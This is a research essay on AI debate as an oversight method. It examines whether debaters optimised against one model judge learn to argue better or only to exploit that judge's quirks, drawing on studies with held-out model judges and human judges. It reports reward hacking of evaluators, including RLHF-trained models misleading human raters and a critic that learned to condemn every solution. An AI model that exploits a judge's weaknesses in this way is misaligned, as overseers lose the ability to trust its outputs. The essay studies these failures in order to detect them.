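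Kenton and colleagues' whole debate procedure raised peak accuracy by about 2 points over the baseline. Arcadia Alignment would have needed around 400 questions to detect an effect of that size at two standard errors. It acknowledges that its method can't identify small gains, and that its estimates get noisier as it optimises the critic more, because the result depends on fewer of the sampled critiques. It calls its evidence inconclusive on whether critic optimisation is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

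There is better evidence that a strong critic helps by giving the judge information than that it helps by opposing the proposer. Prompted critics improved the outcome in two independent studies, but only where the critic had something to offer that the judge lacked. The claim that the critic must be trained depends on a brief report of preliminary runs. That claim is still plausible, because a proposer could learn to exploit a fixed critic, and neither study of prompted critics trained a proposer for long enough to do so.

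A direct test would train some proposers against a frozen critic and others against a trained one, for the same number of steps. Both critics would start from the same model and write the same number of critiques under the same word limit. The test would need several seeds for each critic, and the frozen critic would already have to be better than the judge at recognising errors. Otherwise, the frozen critic's failure would be weak evidence that a critic has to adapt.

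## Would the gains survive a different judge, model or human?

A debater that wins more often before one judge may have learned to argue better, or only to exploit that judge's quirks. Researchers can test this by showing its arguments to a held-out judge. If the debater has learned to find the decisive passage in a story, that passage should convince a new judge too. A phrase that happens to sway GPT-4-Turbo may have no effect on another model or on a person. But success with a new judge doesn't prove that the debater argues better, because many judges share some quirks, such as a preference for long answers, and a trick that exploits a shared quirk will work on both judges.

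### What a held-out judge can reveal

In the most informative version of this test, the trained debater argues against its untrained version, and its win rates are recorded separately for correct and incorrect answers. Each win rate may or may not rise under the held-out judge, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Win rate with correct answers | Win rate with incorrect answers | Most likely explanation |
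|---|---|---|
| Rises | Doesn't rise | The debater has learned to present the evidence for true answers |
| Rises | Rises | It has become more persuasive in general, through better arguments, a quirk that both judges share, or both |
| Doesn't rise | Rises | It has learned to defend false answers in ways that also deceive the new judge |
| Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | What it learned works only on the judge it trained against |

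Most debaters would probably gain something both when arguing for the correct answer and when arguing for an incorrect one, so the sizes of the gains matter. The hypothetical debater from earlier learned a trick worth 100 Elo points on either side, and learned to choose quotations that add 80 points when it is right and 20 when it is wrong, so its correct-side advantage grew from 100 to 160 points. The table shows how it would do against its untrained self, and how accurate each judge would be when the trained debater argues with a copy of itself.

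| | Wins with correct answer | Wins with incorrect answer | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| After training, original judge | 83% | 53% | 72% |
| After training, new judge without the quirk | 74% | 39% | 72% |
| After training, new judge with the same quirk | 83% | 53% | 72% |

If debaters learn a trick that exploits a quirk of the original judge, judge accuracy won't reveal it, because both sides use the trick in self-play and its effects cancel out. Comparing win rates under the original judge and a new one exposes the trick only if the new judge lacks the quirk. If both judges share it, all the figures match and the trick goes undetected.

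Noise in a new judge's decisions can instead make real skill look like overfitting to the original judge. If the new judge often guesses, every win rate moves towards 50%, so a debater's lead shrinks even if the debater never exploited the original judge.

### Other language models as judges

Khan and colleagues tested this by having Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo rejudge a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo had both selected the arguments and judged the matches. In three of these matches, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater with best-of-n selection faced the same model without it. The table gives the best-of-n debater's win rate, averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

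| Candidates per argument | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.3% | 58.7% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

Most of the persuasiveness gained by selecting with GPT-4-Turbo remained when Claude 2.1 was the judge. With 16 candidates, the debater led by about 214 Elo points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 171 with Claude 2.1 and 102 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. With two candidates, it led by about 60 points with all three judges.

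GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts diverged further from GPT-4-Turbo's as selection got stronger. If GPT-3.5-Turbo were only a noisier judge, it should have shrunk all three leads in roughly the same proportion. We would expect the divergence if stronger selection favours features that raise win rates only under GPT-4-Turbo. However, three matches on 291 questions are weak evidence, since each win rate has a standard error of around two points.

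The final rankings also changed with the judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the preferences of the model that selected the arguments and those of the model that judged them. But GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8, 16 and 32 took the top three places under every judge.

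Win rates alone don't show whether the new judges chose the right answer more often. When debaters argued with copies of themselves, accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings for all three judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill. This is the best evidence that the gain isn't specific to one judge. But the paper shows the results for each judge only as graphs, and here too some of the trend may come from better models understanding the stories better, not from selection.

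How much the debates helped also depended on the judge. Valentine wrote after the paper came out that debate "massively beats baselines" with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, but helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave no clear signal with GPT-3.5. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate beat consultancy for all three. A weak judge may therefore gain little from debate even when the trend is rising.

Khan and colleagues also changed the model that selected the arguments, while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When GPT-4-Base selected them, the judge was less accurate, and its accuracy was less closely related to the debaters' skill. This counts against the pessimistic view, because if GPT-4-Turbo had mainly been selecting arguments that exploited its own errors, its verdicts should have improved when another model chose. GPT-4-Turbo may have picked quotations whose relevance it could recognise again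 as judge. Or GPT-4-Base may just be bad at selecting arguments, since it had a strong position bias.

The closest evidence for trained debaters comes from Arnesen and colleagues, who compared their fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge with GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates under the two judges were almost perfectly correlated, so it is unlikely that the debaters were using a trick that works only on the fine-tuned judge. But both judges are OpenAI models and may well share quirks. The correlation is also only in win rates, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o's verdicts became more accurate.

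### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tested this by letting three judges vote on whether an answer was correct. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

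$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

The best jury of three judges reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4. All ten possible juries of three from the five judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Three judges with 89% accuracy would reach about 97% together if their mistakes were independent.

Two of the three models in the best jury came from the same Phi-4 family, so some of this overlap isn't surprising. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate judges appear to share errors. Still, the result suggests that a developer who checks one model judge with two others may learn very little. The judges in this study assessed answers that nobody had optimised against them, and training a debater against one of them could make the shared mistakes far more common.

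People's mistakes seem to overlap less. When Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six human judges on each question and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. By simple majority, five judges who were each 88% accurate and made errors independently would reach about 98.6%. However, each person had read a newly generated debate on the question, so part of the improvement may come from averaging over good and bad debates. If the debater had learned a trick that it used in every debate, voting would help less.

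In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of judges. They used prompts to give some models a true belief about a topic and others a false one, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time if they held the true belief, but switched to it only 8.6% of the time if they held the false one. In panels that mixed different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved judges towards the truth.

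Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of the panels of copies fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show that the variety of models made the difference. Still, the result is a reason to use models from several developers as held-out judges, not just one model under several prompts.

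### What people made of the selected arguments

People are the most important held-out judges, because developers use model judges mainly to save human effort. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 annotators and trained them for a week on easier questions, revealing the correct answer after each one. In the second week they tested them on hard questions without feedback. They dropped the annotators who agreed least with the others or explained their verdicts poorly, which left 21. They didn't use the correct answers to decide whom to keep, because an overseer wouldn't have those answers for questions that nobody can check.

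In the main trial, both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, and GPT-4-Turbo also selected the arguments. The annotators gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares their accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo's.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Arguments selected for a model's approval were still useful to people, who judged them more accurately than the model did. People also had different weaknesses. They were underconfident after debates where GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and their verdicts depended much less on the order of the answers than GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. Questioning the debaters during the debate made no difference to people's accuracy.

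The human judges' mistakes don't look much like the result of exploitation either. The researchers read the transcript behind every wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly, and in 26% it didn't respond properly to its opponent. The judge missed or misread something in 25%, but reasoned badly in only 2% and relied on a mistaken intuition in 5%. Debaters that chose better quotations would have prevented many of these mistakes, as the optimistic view predicts.

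But these findings also depend on the quotation checker. In a survey partway through the project, 81% of the annotators who replied said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. People who rely on quotations are hard to sway with confident language, but they might be much easier to sway in a debate with nothing to verify.

### Whether people did better with stronger debaters

We can't tell from the 88% accuracy in the main trial whether selection helped people, since all of the debaters used best-of-16. Khan and colleagues had tested other debaters with annotators in seven smaller experiments before the main trial. These began with GPT-4 debaters that used no selection, and later ones used best-of-4 or critique-and-refinement with various preference models. When people read a finished debate, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, a range that includes the main trial's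 result.

Selection may make no difference to people, but the experiments couldn't have detected a small benefit. Each experiment used different questions, often only 16, because nobody could judge the same story twice. There was also little room for improvement. People who can read the stories answer about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly, and probably somewhat more of the clearer ones chosen for these debates.

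A further experiment used two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Their Elo ratings across the model judges were 79 and −60, against 141 for the debater in the main trial. People judging their debates were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. At first sight, this matches the trend with model judges.

However, people did about equally well with both weaker debaters, although model judges rated one of them 139 points above the other, a lead that corresponds to winning 69% of matches. The gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo was only 62 points, yet people were clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Perhaps selection by GPT-4-Turbo improved the arguments in ways that matter more to models than to people, and people's accuracy depended mostly on how well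 the underlying model understood the story. This is only a guess, because there were just three debaters, each built on a different model. Nobody has shown that selecting more persuasive arguments from the same model makes people more accurate.

### Debates that both people and models judged

Two other comparisons had people and models judge the same kind of debate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about QuALITY stories. Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the group hired half of New York University's debate team. Human judges were more accurate and better calibrated after these debates than after consultancy. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate didn't have this benefit when GPT-4 argued instead.

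After their study, Khan and colleagues gave the transcripts of the human debates to a GPT-4 judge. The results weren't in the paper, but Valentine reported online that GPT-4 was also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that it agreed with the human judges much more often about debates than about consultancies.

That agreement is encouraging, but some of it follows from the higher accuracy. If two judges are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

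$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$$

of questions. If they are each right 65% of the time, they agree on 54.5%. So even judges with nothing in common except the ability to use good evidence would agree more often about debates.

The debaters in those transcripts had also been trying to persuade people. Valentine wrote that debaters might break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy if they knew their judge was a model, but that this wouldn't count heavily against debate, because current models are far more vulnerable to strange attacks than people are. That is plausible if the final judge is a person. But if developers train the debaters against a model, as most now do in experiments, the model's vulnerability affects what the debaters learn, whoever judges them afterwards.

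In a more recent comparison, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They hid no text from the human or model judges. They chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often the judges picked the correct statement before and after reading a debate. The model judges in this comparison had no beliefs added by prompt.

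| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The same debates helped some judges and left one small model at about chance, although the debaters were not trained against any of them. A developer who measured the effect of debate on GPT-5.2 would have learned little about its effect on Gemma.

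People gained the most, but they also had the most room to gain. Their percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. A group that starts below 50% would improve even if some people just began to guess. The consultancy group started at 51%, so it had less to gain in this way. Another group rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, which suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. However, this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

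### People also have exploitable errors

The evidence suggests that people aren't immune to the tricks that work on models, so a human check at the end of training may not be enough to catch judge hacking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with no opponent, to answer questions and write programs. The usual training reward tracks correctness only imperfectly, and models trained on it learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong.

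For comparison, the researchers trained the model with a perfect reward, which it earned only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Its work became more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". This complicates the use of people as held-out judges, because a fall in human approval can mean that a debater's tricks don't work on people, or that the debater has become more truthful but worse at explaining itself.

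Debate doesn't remove the problem entirely, though an opponent might have exposed the misleading answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested rhetorical tricks in debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add length, logical fallacies, jargon, or an early impression that later evidence might not shift. They then showed each debate to six language models and kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

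This screening is a weak form of selection against model judges, so the human results test whether the gains transfer to people. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Near even odds, that is equivalent to about 60 Elo points. Each of the four tricks had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 percentage points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

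So tricks that sway models can also sway people, including people who earn a bonus for finding the culprit. The study can't show that the screening mattered, because it didn't test on people the rewritten debates that failed to sway a model. It may also overstate the danger. The researchers rewrote only one side and left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or complain about jargon. If both sides had used the tricks, much of the effect might have cancelled out.

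Keeping only confident verdicts is one possible defence. In Khan and colleagues' trial, people who reported at least 75% confidence after reading a debate were right 94% of the time, and 65% of verdicts met that threshold. In Carro and colleagues' study, a similar threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. But neither study used debaters trained to win. Confidence may be a worse guide to accuracy when debaters have learned to make judges feel confident.

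### The missing test of trained debaters

No published study appears to have put debaters trained by reinforcement learning before human judges, the combination that matters most for debate as a training method. Anthropic's 2023 project didn't use human judges, as Khan and colleagues note. Arnesen and colleagues in 2024, and Wells and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues in 2026, reported results from model judges. Carro and colleagues prompted their debaters without training them. People have judged selected arguments and, in the RLHF study, the work of a trained model with no opponent.

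An experiment to settle this question would train debaters against one frozen judge and save copies at several points, from the start of training until well after that judge's accuracy stops rising. Each copy would debate the original debater, defending the correct answer in half of the debates and the incorrect one in the other half, and would also debate itself. The original judge, several models from other developers and a group of people would then judge the same transcripts without knowing which copy wrote them.

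For each judge, the researchers would plot the debater's win rates when defending correct and incorrect answers. If the win rate for correct answers rises faster with every judge, including people, the training has taught the debater something useful about defending the truth. If both win rates rise with the original judge but stay flat with the others, the debater has learned that judge's quirks. The most worrying result would be for the win rate on incorrect answers to rise fastest with human judges, because human judgment is the usual final check and it would fail as well.

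The human part would be expensive but feasible. Suppose people's accuracy starts at about 80% and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change between two copies, at the usual 5% significance level. Each copy then needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

verdicts, or more if many of them concern the same question. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human verdicts over their whole project, enough for about six copies. At the $35 an hour they paid, a thousand hours of judging costs $35,000.

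Quirks shared by all the judges would still go unnoticed, so the researchers should also edit some transcripts. They could remove the bold type, emphatic language or stock opening that had become common during training, leave the evidence unchanged, and have new judges read the result. If the debater's win rate falls sharply, its persuasiveness depended on the style. This works only for tricks that someone has spotted, but comparing transcripts from early and late in training would help find them.

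As a first step, groups that have already trained debaters could show their saved transcripts to other models and to people, without any new training. For the runs in which a critic learned to condemn every solution, this would show whether people who couldn't solve the problem themselves would also believe the critic.
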